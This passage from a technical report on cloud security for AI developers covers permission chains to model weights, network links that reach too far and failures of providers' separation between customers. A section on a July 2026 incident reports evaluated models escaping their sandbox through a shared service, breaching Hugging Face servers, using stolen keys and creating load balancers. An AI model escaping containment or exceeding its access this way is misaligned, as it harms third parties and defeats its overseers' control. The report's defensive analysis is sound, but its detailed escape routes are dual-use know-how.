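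Removing arrow 1 would stop the researchers but leave the evaluation role able to read all the weights. Hostile code in the evaluation zone could still use the path, and so could a model that escaped its sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Removing arrow 2 would break the evaluators' work without closing the path. Removing arrow 4 would disrupt nobody's work, and the developer should do it the same day, but the next mistaken permission to read the weights bucket would reopen the path.

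Arrow 3 is the best single link to cut. The developer gives the shared bucket its own key, re-encrypts the copies with it and withdraws the evaluation role's permission to use the weights key. A later mistake in a bucket policy then exposes only files that the evaluation role can't open. A quicker option is to add a condition to the weights key's policy that lets the evaluation role use the key only for requests labeled with the shared bucket. The label, called the encryption context, is the name of the file or its bucket, which S3 attaches when it asks the key service to decrypt a file. This option takes a few lines and no copying, but it relies on nobody loosening the condition.

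On Google Cloud, the storage service normally holds the permission to use the key, so arrow 4 would have exposed the weights before anybody added arrow 3.

Reviewing each account alone would not find this path, because no policy in any account mentions both research and weights. The research account has a role that can assume another role but has no permissions on any weights. The evaluation account has a role that trusts research and reads shared checkpoints, as intended. The weights account's policies mention evaluation but not research, and the keys account's policy mentions one evaluation role. A scanner set to report only access from outside the organization would also miss the path, because all four accounts are inside it.

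Separate tools cause the same problem as separate accounts. Prowler's *State of Cloud Security 2026* (2026) describes an engineer whose findings about roles, buckets and software flaws are in different consoles, so she has to work out by hand whether they connect. Prowler sells a product that addresses this, but the worked example supports the description.

Attackers look for connected paths. Datadog reports that autonomous agents can now chain ordinary weaknesses, such as over-broad credentials and long-lived secrets, into intrusions that last several days. Initial access may be easy to get. Datadog found that 60 percent of organizations ran versions of third-party packages released less than 24 hours earlier, and recent malware in such packages searches for cloud credentials. A research environment where people install new packages every day is a likely entry point for this malware.

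### The leak from Microsoft's AI research storage

Microsoft's AI research division had a public GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, with code for image recognition models and a link to download the models from Azure storage. In June 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the link also gave access to private data in the same storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reported 38 terabytes of this data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

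The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, Azure's form of signed link. An AWS signed link covers one request, such as downloading a particular file, and lasts at most seven days. The type of token in Microsoft's link can cover a whole storage account, allow any action and last as long as its creator chooses. This one gave full control of the entire account, so a stranger could have deleted or replaced files as well as read them. The published models were in a format that can carry code, and Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in every model in the account. Anyone who trusted the repository would then have run that code.

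According to the repository's history, a developer first published the token on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, somebody changed the date to October 6, 2051. Wiz reported the problem on June 22, 2023, Microsoft disabled the token two days later, and both companies published their accounts on September 18.

An administrator who inspected the account would have seen private storage. The token's creator signed it in a browser with the storage account's key. Azure didn't log the signing, and it kept no list of tokens that an administrator could check. Canceling the token required replacing the key, which disabled every other token signed with it.

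Microsoft (2023) said that the exposure came from an overly permissive token an employee had created, not from a vulnerability in Azure. It also said that no customer data was exposed and that no other internal services were at risk. The claim about internal services is hard to reconcile with the passwords and keys Wiz found, although it could be right if those credentials no longer worked. Microsoft did not state whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

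Microsoft's own scanner had detected the link earlier but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. The company fixed that fault. The detection it supplies to GitHub had flagged only links to especially sensitive content, and Microsoft expanded it to cover any token with an excessive lifetime or permissions. It advised customers to use links that last one hour or less and cover as little as a single file.

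The leak exposed private files because a researcher shared files in the quickest way available and the private ones happened to be in the same storage account. No attacker had to be inside the network. The private files were not model weights that Microsoft wanted to keep secret, but weights could leak the same way. A separate account for published files would have limited the token to files that were already public.

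### How common these grants are

Most of the available figures come from security companies, which collect them from their customers' cloud accounts. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covered thousands of organizations, with data from September 2024, and the 2026 edition used similar methods. Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) drew on billions of cloud assets in live use. Tenable (2025) and Tenable (2026) focused on AI services.

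| Finding | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with cross-account AWS roles that require neither multi-factor authentication nor an external ID | 20% | Orca Security, 2025 |
| Roles for outside companies without an external ID | 2% | Datadog, 2024 |
| Roles for outside companies that can read all data or take over the account | 10% | Datadog, 2024 |
| AWS virtual machines with excessive access to data, such as every bucket in the account | 17.6% | Datadog, 2024 |
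| Organizations with an S3 bucket that anyone can read | 17% | Orca Security, 2025 |
| S3 buckets that are public | 1.48% | Datadog, 2024 |
| Azure storage containers that are public | 2.6% | Datadog, 2024 |
| Public storage that contains sensitive data | 9% | Tenable, 2025 |
| Users of Amazon Bedrock with an overly permissive AI training bucket | 5% | Tenable, 2025 |
| Organizations with overprivileged AI identities | 18% | Tenable, 2026 |

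Orca's 20 percent is the share of organizations with at least one such role, while Datadog's 2 percent is a share of roles, so both can be true. Datadog's average organization had about ten roles for outside companies. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of lacking an external ID, about 18 percent of organizations would have at least one without it. That this is close to Orca's figure is partly luck, since half the organizations had three or fewer roles for outside companies, and Orca's figure isn't limited to those roles. Public buckets follow the same pattern, with a small share of buckets being public but a much larger share of companies having at least one.

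If a role's trust policy names a particular account, an attacker who wants to assume the role has to guess its identifier and also either control an identity in that account or trick the account's owner into making the request. Orca overstates the danger when it comments that guessing the identifier is enough. For roles between a company's own accounts, an external ID adds little, because there is no third party for an attacker to trick.

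Tenable also found that 14 percent of Bedrock users had at least one AI training bucket for which they had not explicitly blocked public access. Those buckets aren't necessarily public, because AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. More worryingly, 77 percent of organizations that had set up Google Cloud's Vertex AI notebooks, which data scientists use for experiments, had at least one running under the overprivileged default service account. Whoever controls such a notebook may be able to read storage throughout its project.

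The headline figures overstate how common guardrails against these connections are. Datadog found that 55 percent of organizations used some form of data perimeter in September 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most wrote the rules bucket by bucket, and only 2.3 percent put them in SCPs and 0.4 percent in RCPs. Datadog also counted any organization with at least one policy statement that used a relevant condition key, so a company that limited one bucket to its office IP address would qualify. Datadog (2025) reported that 70 percent of organizations had all their AWS accounts in an AWS organization, so many companies have accounts that no organization guardrail covers.

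None of the surveys separates out frontier AI developers, which may be more careful than the average customer and also have far more valuable files. The surveys count single weak grants, so they roughly indicate how common such grants are but don't measure how often a chain of grants connects research to production.

### Changes that cut the paths, and their cost to researchers

Most researchers who take on an evaluation role want to run a test or find out why one failed. They can instead submit the test to a scheduler in the evaluation account and read the results and error messages from a bucket that holds nothing else, which removes arrow 1. Long tests also no longer fail when the session ends, because AWS doesn't apply its one-hour cap on chained roles to programs that use their own machine's role. However, researchers can no longer investigate a failing test by hand. A debugging copy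 of the evaluation account with a small, unimportant model would cover many of those cases, and a temporary role that a colleague approves could cover the rest.

The developer can keep arrow 1 from returning with an organization guardrail, an RCP attached to the evaluation account. The RCP stops any account not on a short list from taking on the evaluation account's roles, even if a careless trust policy would allow it. The RCP has to exempt AWS services, which take on roles for machines and jobs, and the list should include the account from which central administrators work.

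Trust policies and bucket policies should name single roles, but AWS links each name to the role that existed when the policy was saved. If an engineer deletes the role and recreates it under the same name, access stops until someone saves the policy again. Teams that rebuild their roles automatically will often run into this, and some will be tempted to go back to naming the whole account.

Each group of readers should also have its own encryption key. Re-encrypting the files takes little machine time, but someone must track which key belongs to which group, and researchers will sometimes have to wait because a file is encrypted with the wrong key.

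Wiz recommended sharing files with outsiders from a dedicated storage account that holds nothing else. For time-limited sharing on Azure, it recommended tokens tied to a user's login, which last at most seven days. An Azure Policy rule can require storage accounts to refuse requests signed with the account's key, which disables the type of token involved in the Microsoft leak. Wiz also suggested logging every use of a token, but Azure charges for logs by volume, so this could be expensive for a training bucket that handles many requests.

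Links that expire quickly interrupt researchers' downloads. Downloading a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, so a link that lasts an hour only works if the download tool requests new links as it goes. If the tool can't, a researcher will probably ask for a longer-lasting link, much as somebody at Microsoft changed an expired token to last 30 years. The developer should build renewal into the tool before making the links expire sooner.

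Removing unused permissions also shrinks the graph. Tafani-Dereeper recommends AWS's IAM Access Analyzer and Google Cloud's Policy Intelligence, which compare the permissions an identity has with those it has used. Google limits Policy Intelligence to customers of its wider security product. These tools would have flagged arrow 4 if they covered bucket policies as well as roles. They can also suggest removing a permission that a job needs only once a year, for instance to restore a model from a backup, so somebody who knows the job should check each suggestion.

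The most direct check is to search the graph. A program collects the policies, key grants and sharing lists from every account, draws the arrows and looks for any path from a research identity to the weights. It has to include the rights to attach and edit roles, or it will miss some of the shortest paths. The developer can run the search on each proposed change before merging it and reject any that creates a new path. In the example, the developer would have rejected arrow 3, and the keys team would have learned about the old bucket statement that day. Each change would take a few minutes longer, and somebody has to maintain a list of the paths that the developer accepts on purpose, with an owner and an end date for each.

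## Network links that reach further than intended: peering, transit gateways and shared networks

Even if roles, bucket policies and keys let no research identity read the weights, a research machine might still be able to connect to a training machine, because traffic between machines needs no role. Developers link their virtual networks so that staff can work on the clusters from the office and every cluster can get software packages, logins and monitoring. But a link can also open a path to networks that nobody was thinking of when they added it.

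### Direct and transitive reachability

Network A reaches network B directly, written A → B, if a machine in A can open a connection to a machine in B. This requires a route from A to B, a route back for the replies, and firewall rules on both sides that allow the connection.

A can also reach C through B, which is transitive reachability. At the address level, a router passes A's packets on to C. At the application level, a program in B accepts a request from A and then opens its own connection to C. The provider sees two ordinary connections, both of which the developer allowed. Writing →* for "can reach, directly or through others":

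A →* C ⇔ A → C, or there is a machine b such that A →* b, b → C and b passes requests on

The developer controls each network link with routes and firewall rules. Whether a machine passes requests from one link to another depends on its software, which route tables don't describe. An intruder who takes over the machine can make it pass on anything, so a careful review assumes that every reachable machine might do so.

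### Peering

Peering joins two virtual networks so that their machines can communicate over private addresses. The networks can belong to different cloud accounts, and both owners have to agree to the link.

Peering isn't transitive at the address level. If the research and training networks each peer with a shared services network, a research machine still can't send packets through it to training. On AWS, an administrator could route packets for training over the link to shared services, but AWS would drop them, because a peering link delivers only to addresses in the network at its far end. For the same reason, a network can't use its peer's internet gateway or VPN connection.

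Azure's peering isn't transitive by default either, but administrators can change settings to let peered networks use a central network's VPN gateway or accept packets forwarded by a firewall there. Many companies rely on these settings, so anyone reviewing an Azure network has to check the settings on each link as well as the list of links.

The clouds also differ in how much a new link opens. An AWS administrator adds routes by hand and can limit them to one subnet. Google Cloud automatically exchanges routes for the subnets on both sides. Azure's default firewall rules accept traffic from anywhere in the virtual network, and Azure counts peered networks as part of it, so two networks with default rules are fully open to each other once they are peered. AWS and Google Cloud normally refuse incoming connections until a rule allows them.

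Connecting every pair of *n* networks by peering takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five networks and 190 for twenty. Companies that want most of their networks connected therefore tend to replace peering with a central router.

### Transit gateways

A transit gateway is AWS's central router. Each virtual network attaches to it once, and the gateway's own route tables determine where traffic from each attachment can go. Each attachment uses one of these tables, but routes to its addresses can appear in several.

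By default, an AWS transit gateway assigns each new attachment to the same route table and adds the new network's addresses to it, so the gateway can route traffic between any two attached networks. Each virtual network still needs its own route to the gateway, but administrators often add a single route that covers all the company's private addresses. After that, only the firewall rules on individual machines block traffic between the networks. Azure's Virtual WAN also connects all attached networks by default, as does the standard mesh layout in Google Cloud's Network Connectivity Center.

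The transit gateway usually has its own account. KubeDojo's *Module 8.1*, an online lesson on designing cloud organizations, recommends a network hub account so that network staff can manage the gateway without access to anyone's workloads. But if the attached networks already send all private traffic to the gateway, an administrator of the hub account can connect two of them without any permission in either network's account.

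### Shared networks

Several teams can also put their machines in one virtual network. In Google Cloud's Shared VPC, a host project owns the network and other projects attach to it. KubeDojo calls this one of the cleanest forms of centralized networking, because one team manages the addresses, routes and firewall rules while the others run their own clusters. AWS similarly lets an account share individual subnets with other accounts.

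A shared network is the weakest of these arrangements for keeping zones apart. Every subnet has a route to every other, and the customer can't delete those routes. Separation depends on firewall rules and on permissions that control who can put a machine in which subnet. On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant use of one subnet or of the whole network. If researchers can use the whole network, they can start a machine in the training subnet, where firewall rules based on addresses will treat it as a training machine.

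Google Cloud's firewall rules can match network tags, which are labels on machines, but anyone who can edit a machine can normally add a tag to it. Rules that match the machine's service account are safer, because attaching a service account requires permission to use that account.

A shared network also weakens the data perimeter. If research and training share an AWS virtual network, the condition key `aws:SourceVpc` has the same value for both, so a bucket rule can't use it to allow one and block the other. Sharing works well for research teams that would trust one another anyway, but training should have its own network.

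### One-way private links

A private link exposes one service instead of a whole network. The service's owner publishes it, and the other network gets a private endpoint for reaching it. AWS PrivateLink, Google's Private Service Connect and Azure Private Link all let customers publish their own services this way. Machines on the endpoint's side can open connections to the service, but the service can't use the link to open connections back.

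Only one side of the link can start a connection, but data flows in both directions once the connection is open, so a training job that can only send requests to a checkpoint service can still download a whole model through it. The developer should therefore choose the direction based on which side it trusts less. If the weights zone publishes the service, it cannot start connections to training through the link, but hostile code in training can send requests to the service.

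A service reached over a private link may forward the requests it receives. If that service can reach the internet, every network with an endpoint for it may be able to as well, unless the service refuses requests bound for the internet.

### Five networks and ten pairs

Suppose a developer has five virtual networks on AWS and joins them with four peering links:

```
corporate ---+
             |
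             +--- shared services --- training --- weights
             |
research ----+
```

The corporate network connects staff laptops. The shared services network holds the package mirror, build system and monitoring tools that the other networks need. The small weights network holds the release program. The weights network had no outside connections in the earlier design, but here somebody has linked it to the training network so that jobs can request checkpoints directly. The buckets are outside all five networks, so reaching the weights network doesn't by itself give an intruder access to any files, but it does let them attack the release program, whose role can read every finished model.

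| Pair | Joined by peering alone | Networks that must pass requests on | Joined by a transit gateway with default routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate and shared services | Yes | None | Yes |
| Research and shared services | Yes | None | Yes |
| Shared services and training | Yes | None | Yes |
| Training and weights | Yes | None | Yes |
| Corporate and research | No | Shared services | Yes |
| Corporate and training | No | Shared services | Yes |
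| Research and training | No | Shared services | Yes |
| Shared services and weights | No | Training | Yes |
| Corporate and weights | No | Shared services and training | Yes |
| Research and weights | No | Shared services and training | Yes |

Peering joins 4 of the 10 pairs of networks. If only shared services runs a program that forwards requests, the total rises to 7. If only training runs one, the total is 5. If both do, all 10 pairs are joined, although the developer built only four links and the route tables haven't changed.

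Forwarding programs are common in a shared services network because it exists to serve other networks. A build system starts jobs in the training environment on instructions from the research environment. A package mirror fetches files that its users can't fetch themselves. KubeDojo recommends centralizing the software registry, build pipelines and monitoring, partly so that the company scans each software image only once. This is sensible for most companies, but for an AI developer it connects research and training through a machine that both depend on.

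When five networks are attached to a transit gateway with default routing, all 10 pairs are connected at the address level, with no need for a forwarding program. Attaching a sixth network, perhaps for a contractor, connects five more pairs, including the contractor's network and the one that holds the model weights.

### Route tables that restore the separation

The developer can give the gateway four route tables instead of one:

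| Route table | Networks that use it | Destinations it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Corporate, research | Shared services |
| Services | Shared services | Corporate, research, training |
| Training | Training | Shared services, weights |
| Weights | Weights | Training |

The gateway now connects the same four pairs of networks as the peering links. The corporate and research networks can share a route table without reaching each other, because the table contains neither network's addresses.

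The developer should also turn off the gateway's two defaults, which assign new attachments to a table and add their addresses to it. A new network then has no connections through the gateway until somebody configures them. A drop route, which discards packets for a given range of addresses, also protects against later mistakes. For example, a fixed drop route for the weights network in the staff table overrides a route for the same range that the gateway later learns automatically.

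A shared exit to the internet can reconnect networks that these tables separate. Companies often send all outbound traffic through one exit network. If that network has routes back to every other network, a research machine's packet for training can go to the exit, where the address-translating gateway forwards it to training with the gateway's own address as the source. Routes that drop traffic to the company's private addresses prevent this if they are in every table that leads to the exit. Permitted networks stay reachable because their routes cover smaller address ranges, and the transit gateway uses the most specific match.

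Anyone who can edit the transit gateway's route tables can undo this separation. The service control policy (SCP) on the weights account stops every role except the deployment role from creating gateway attachments, but it doesn't cover the route tables, which belong to the account that owns the gateway. The developer needs a similar policy on that account to restrict who can edit them.

None of these tables affects the forwarding programs in shared services and training. The developer can address those by splitting shared services in two, with one copy for corporate and research and another for training. Even if every network forwards requests, only 6 of the 15 pairs among the resulting six networks are joined, and no path leads from corporate or research to training or weights.

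The training side still needs packages and jobs from the research side. Reviewed packages can cross through a storage bucket that the research side writes to and the training side reads from, though this links the two sides through identity permissions, which has its own risks. Researchers can submit jobs over a private link to the training scheduler. That link reopens a path between the sides, because a scheduler runs code on behalf of whoever submits it. But the developer then has one program to guard instead of every service that research and training share. The developer also has to maintain a second set of mirrors and monitoring tools, and new packages take longer to reach training.

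### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers, because the test was meant to measure their full ability. Each run had its own container, an isolated environment for running programs, and separate controls blocked direct connections to the internet. The models still reached the internet through a shared internal service that had access to it.

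Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of its clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

By July 19 the models also had administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. In OpenAI's cloud, they created internet-facing load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines. These may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products.

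OpenAI had several earlier chances to see that its isolated workloads could reach the internet. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic in the research environment, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run. On July 5, OpenAI took the shared service offline after an outage, then blocked the known weaknesses. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day models had internet access again. The repairs had fixed specific flaws, but the rebuilt service still connected the isolated workloads to the outside.

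In its technical report on the incident, published on August 26, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient". The workloads could still reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that might provide indirect paths out. No workload had a direct connection to the internet, but each could reach a machine that did.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes an earlier example from OpenAI. The security firm Check Point showed that ChatGPT's tool for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed domain name lookups, which could carry data in both directions. OpenAI deployed a fix on February 20, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

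### What OpenAI removed, blocked and redesigned

OpenAI began cutting network links on July 20, the day it found that its own evaluation was connected to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its August report describes a wider redesign.

| Boundary | Immediate response | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | Denied all of it from the sandboxes at first | A short list of approved destinations, with limits on indirect paths |
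| Shared package service | Blocked the sandboxes' access to it, then removed it from their environment | Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Web cache, which fetches internet pages for workloads | Reduced connections and deleted the sandboxes' private links to it | Available to high-risk workloads only for specific tasks, and to others case by case |
| Cloud network settings | Prevented the creation of internet-facing load balancers | Controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries |
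| Host machine | Required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine | Separate network restrictions at the sandbox and the cluster |
| Weights of the unreleased research model and others in its family | Stopped these models and locked down their weights | Moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys |

The most useful change is probably the rule that bars high-risk workloads from both direct and transitive internet access. An engineer who adds a service now has to check what it can reach as well as who can reach it. The ban on workloads changing their own boundaries addresses the problem with the load balancers. A network that is closed when the developer reviews it can be open an hour later if something inside it holds a credential that can edit the network.

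The two layers of network restriction help only if they fail separately. If a sandbox rule and a cluster firewall take their settings from the same program, one mistake could remove both. OpenAI describes the layers as independent but doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they are.

The web cache is still an indirect path, though a narrower one than a package service open to every workload. OpenAI says it wants even a fully compromised cluster to have "minimal, if any, paths outward", a goal that allows for some paths. Approved connections also pass through systems that check for intrusions and unusually large transfers.

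OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behavior with the research organization METR, took no payment from OpenAI but did not assess the planned remedies. The public evidence for the redesign is therefore OpenAI's own description, and OpenAI was still making some of the changes when it published the report.

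### Credentials shared between Hugging Face's clusters

According to the security vendor Anzenna, one internal credential gave full administrator rights across Hugging Face's clusters. Running several clusters should have confined the damage, but separate networks offer little protection in that situation, because anyone with the credential who can reach another cluster's control interface can administer that cluster.

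According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company initially responded by revoking and replacing the affected credentials and starting to replace others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened its admission controls, the checks a cluster runs on each new workload before accepting it.

Replacing a stolen credential shuts out the thief, but a new credential that opens all the same clusters creates the same risk. Hugging Face did not say in that disclosure whether each cluster now has its own credential. A developer with separate research and training clusters should give each its own credentials, and neither cluster should accept the other's.

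A credential can also be used to create a network link. Hugging Face used Tailscale's private networking software, which lets any machine with a valid key join the network from anywhere. During the intrusion, the models used a stolen reusable key to add 181 machines. Tailscale found no flaw in its software and put much of the blame on long-lived keys. It recommended credentials that expire quickly, or a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that the workload never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but short-lived keys would help with any vendor's product. It may be simplest to keep private networking software off machines in a training zone, since the links it creates don't appear in the cloud's route tables.

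### An ordinary failure or a new kind of threat

Security specialists disagree about what the incident means for network design. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI made a familiar mistake by isolating the agents from one another but letting all of them reach a component with internet access. Many agents also used the same login for that component, so it treated them as a single user. Browser makers have long assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail and have limited what an attacker gains when it does. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make that assumption, although it was testing models on their ability to break into software.

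Anzenna similarly argues that a competent human tester would have recognized every weakness at Hugging Face, and says that Hugging Face itself called them familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center also considers the escape a classic containment failure, but it sees the attack's speed and lack of human direction as new. It warns that a company may benefit from describing its own product as dangerously capable.

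OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. It argues that companies can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by the attention of a few people. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that a reviewer would rate as minor one at a time. The agents in this incident also found previously unknown flaws, which the developer couldn't have fixed in advance. Redwood Research put the number of agents involved at roughly 1,200.

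What happened the day after evaluations resumed in July supports both arguments. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the models found another almost immediately, which few human intruders would manage. But the new route was in the same shared service. If OpenAI had removed that service from the isolated zone on July 5, as it did after July 20, the models would have had to find a way out elsewhere.

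SANS Internet Storm Center also took some comfort from tests in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of exploitation tasks. OpenAI's August report weakens that reassurance, because its models together had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's total combines many models and attempts, but an attacker can also try many times.

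OpenAI agrees that segmentation and limited permissions matter as much as ever. The remaining question is how long a developer can leave an indirect path open before something uses it. Human testers who visit once a year might miss a shared service that connects two zones, or report it as a medium risk to fix next quarter. Capable models with access to tools can look for such paths all day while they run in a training environment, and they don't report the ones they find.

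### Checking what each zone can reach

The large clouds provide tools, such as AWS's Reachability Analyzer and Google Cloud's Connectivity Tests, that use routes and firewall rules to work out whether one machine can connect to another. These tools would detect the connections allowed by a transit gateway with default routing. They wouldn't show that a package mirror fetches files for anyone who asks, because that depends on the mirror's software.

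A developer can include the software by listing what each zone can reach directly, then what each of those services can reach, and continuing until the list stops growing. In the five-network example, research reaches shared services in one step, corporate and training in two, and weights in three. At each step, the developer can ask whether the service needs to accept that caller and whether it needs that onward connection. For instance, a package mirror for training could hold only approved packages and have no internet access.

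The list goes out of date quickly. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. The company plans to test its research environments regularly with its own models and to use automated probes to check that controls still work. Probes work well for network links, because a small program in each zone can try the forbidden connections every few minutes and alert someone if one succeeds. The program can try only the paths somebody thought of, so it is worth adding tests by models. Those models need to run in an environment at least as closed as the one they test, with a person ready to stop them.

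## When the provider's own separation between customers fails

Tenant isolation is the provider's separation between its customers. Unlike the boundaries described so far, it is not something a developer can set up or inspect. A developer can test the links between its own networks, but not those inside the provider. Accounts, guardrails and endpoint policies are rules that the provider's software checks for the developer. An attacker who compromises a layer beneath that software, or impersonates someone else to it, does not have to satisfy those rules.

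Isolation can fail in three ways:

- Another customer's program breaks out of its container or virtual machine and reaches the physical host.
- A service that works for every customer accepts a request from the wrong one.
- An attacker obtains the provider's own authority, by stealing the keys that sign its logins or by taking over an employee's account.

In the six-account layout, a program that escapes onto a training machine's host could read weights from memory. An attacker might get a storage or analytics service to return files from the weights bucket. With forged logins, the attacker could become an administrator of all six accounts.

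### Ordinary customers on three AI platforms

In 2024 Wiz published studies of three platforms that run AI models for their customers. In each study, the researchers signed up as ordinary customers and submitted a model or a job. This let them run their own code on the platform, because some model formats can contain code and a training job is code. Only the platform's isolation then separated them from other customers.

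Wiz uploaded an altered copy of a public model to Hugging Face. Hugging Face scans for models that carry dangerous code, but it still ran the ones it flagged because many legitimate models use the same format. The researchers' container could reach the metadata service of its host machine. Through that service they obtained the machine's role in the cluster, which let them read secrets they could have used to gain further access.

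A second Hugging Face service builds and hosts customers' applications. Its build process stored the resulting images in a registry shared by many customers. Any build could read or overwrite every image in that registry, so a hostile customer could have put code into other customers' applications. Wiz advised blocking containers' access to the metadata service and requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and began using Wiz's scanning product.

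Replicate, which also hosts models, used a more restricted container. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, it had no cluster credentials and no easy way onto the host, but it shared its network connection with a helper container. That helper kept an unencrypted, already logged-in connection to a queue carrying many customers' prompts and results. The researchers inserted commands into that connection to divert a request belonging to a second account of their own, and showed that they could change the answer. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and describes the fix only as new mitigations.

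The business software company SAP put a proxy beside each customer's job on its AI Core platform to keep the job off the internal network. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that SAP refused jobs that asked to run as the machine's top administrator but accepted jobs that asked to run as the proxy's own user, which the network rules exempted. Once past the proxy, Wiz's researchers found several internal services that required no login. Six file stores held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer, and a deployment tool let the researchers make themselves administrators of the whole cluster.

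SAP fixed the first flaw on February 16, 2024, about three weeks after the report. Within two weeks, Wiz used two new flaws to get around the fix. SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15.

For an AI developer, the most worrying thing Wiz could reach at SAP was customers' stored credentials for their own accounts on AWS and other clouds. A developer that gives a platform a long-lived key to its training bucket depends on the platform's separation between customers as much as on its own trust policies. Wiz traced the weakness partly to Kubernetes, which connects a platform's management software to its customers' jobs through shared identities, machines and networks. A platform that gives each customer a separate cluster has fewer such connections to misconfigure.

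### A flaw in software that most GPU providers share

Containers on one machine share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program inside it must also break through the virtualization layer to reach the host. Containers have less overhead, and many AI platforms use them to put several customers on one GPU server.

A container needs parts of the host's GPU driver, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies as the container starts. The toolkit runs with full privileges on the host while it handles an image that the customer wrote, so an error in this step can give the customer control of the host.

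The toolkit has had several such errors. In CVE-2024-0132, it checked file paths before using them, and a crafted image could change what the paths pointed to in between. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* lists versions up to 1.16.1 as vulnerable. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on September 25 (Apostol, 2024, *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments*). Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that the patch did not fully fix the flaw, and by February 2025 the bypass had its own CVE number.

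Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported in May 2025. A helper program with full rights on the host took some of its settings from the customer's image, and one of those settings could make the program load the customer's code. NVIDIA published the fix on July 15.

Many providers install the same toolkit, so one working attack applies to all of them until they patch. Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the 2024 flaw to reach the host at two providers. At Replicate, this led them to a password for the same customer queue that Wiz had reached before. At DigitalOcean, it led them to the credentials described earlier, for a cluster of more than 700 machines. The damage depended on what each provider had left on the host.

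Wiz held back the details of the 2024 flaw so that NVIDIA and the cloud providers could patch first. A small provider outside such arrangements learns of a flaw on the same day as the attackers. Customers usually can't see which software version a managed platform runs. Developers that run their own clusters can, but they have to patch the clusters themselves and should start with those where models run untrusted code. More broadly, Wiz advises putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around any container whose contents somebody else controls.

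### GPU specialists and shared processors in 2026

In August 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reported on how well smaller providers keep customers apart. It covered 32 clusters from 25 GPU specialists, known as neoclouds. The tests ran between April and July and used published flaws, some more than three years old, and AI models with their normal safeguards on.

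On some clusters the researchers could see information about other customers because the provider had left server management networks open, failed to divide the ordinary network, or left out the security keys that divide an InfiniBand network. On others they broke out of containers and virtual machines and gained full control of the shared server. In one case a series of flaws let them run code as another customer, which they demonstrated between two of their own accounts. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities, AI labs and one national intelligence agency. Either the providers confirmed the fixes or the researchers checked them.

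SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the study, ranks these providers and sells research on them, so it benefits from attention to the differences between them. Its test of a good design is still useful: no single mistake, such as a missed patch, should be enough to expose another customer's data.

Virtual machines may give less protection on GPU servers than on other servers. Hedgehog, which sells networking for these clusters, argues that providers turn off a hardware feature called the IOMMU to get full GPU speed. The IOMMU limits which memory a device can read, so a GPU without it could reach another customer's memory. Hedgehog concludes that the network is the strongest boundary left, a conclusion that favors its own product. A renter can ask the provider whether the IOMMU is on.

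Virtual machines on one host also share a processor. In 2025, researchers leaked data through the shared processor on Google Cloud and AWS with an attack called L1TF Reloaded, which builds on a processor flaw that SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* describes as seven years old. CyberScoop reported that AWS limited the leak to non-sensitive data from the host, and that Google paid its largest cloud bounty, more than $150,000. The researchers rented dedicated hosts for the test so that no other customer would be affected.

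### Services that answered the wrong customer

The large clouds have had fewer public escapes of this kind. Many of their known failures are in services that all customers share. Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, has had two such failures.

In August 2021, researchers found that a notebook feature in Azure Cosmos DB could give a user another customer's main database key. Microsoft said in *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) that it fixed the flaw immediately and asked customers whose keys might have been affected to replace them.

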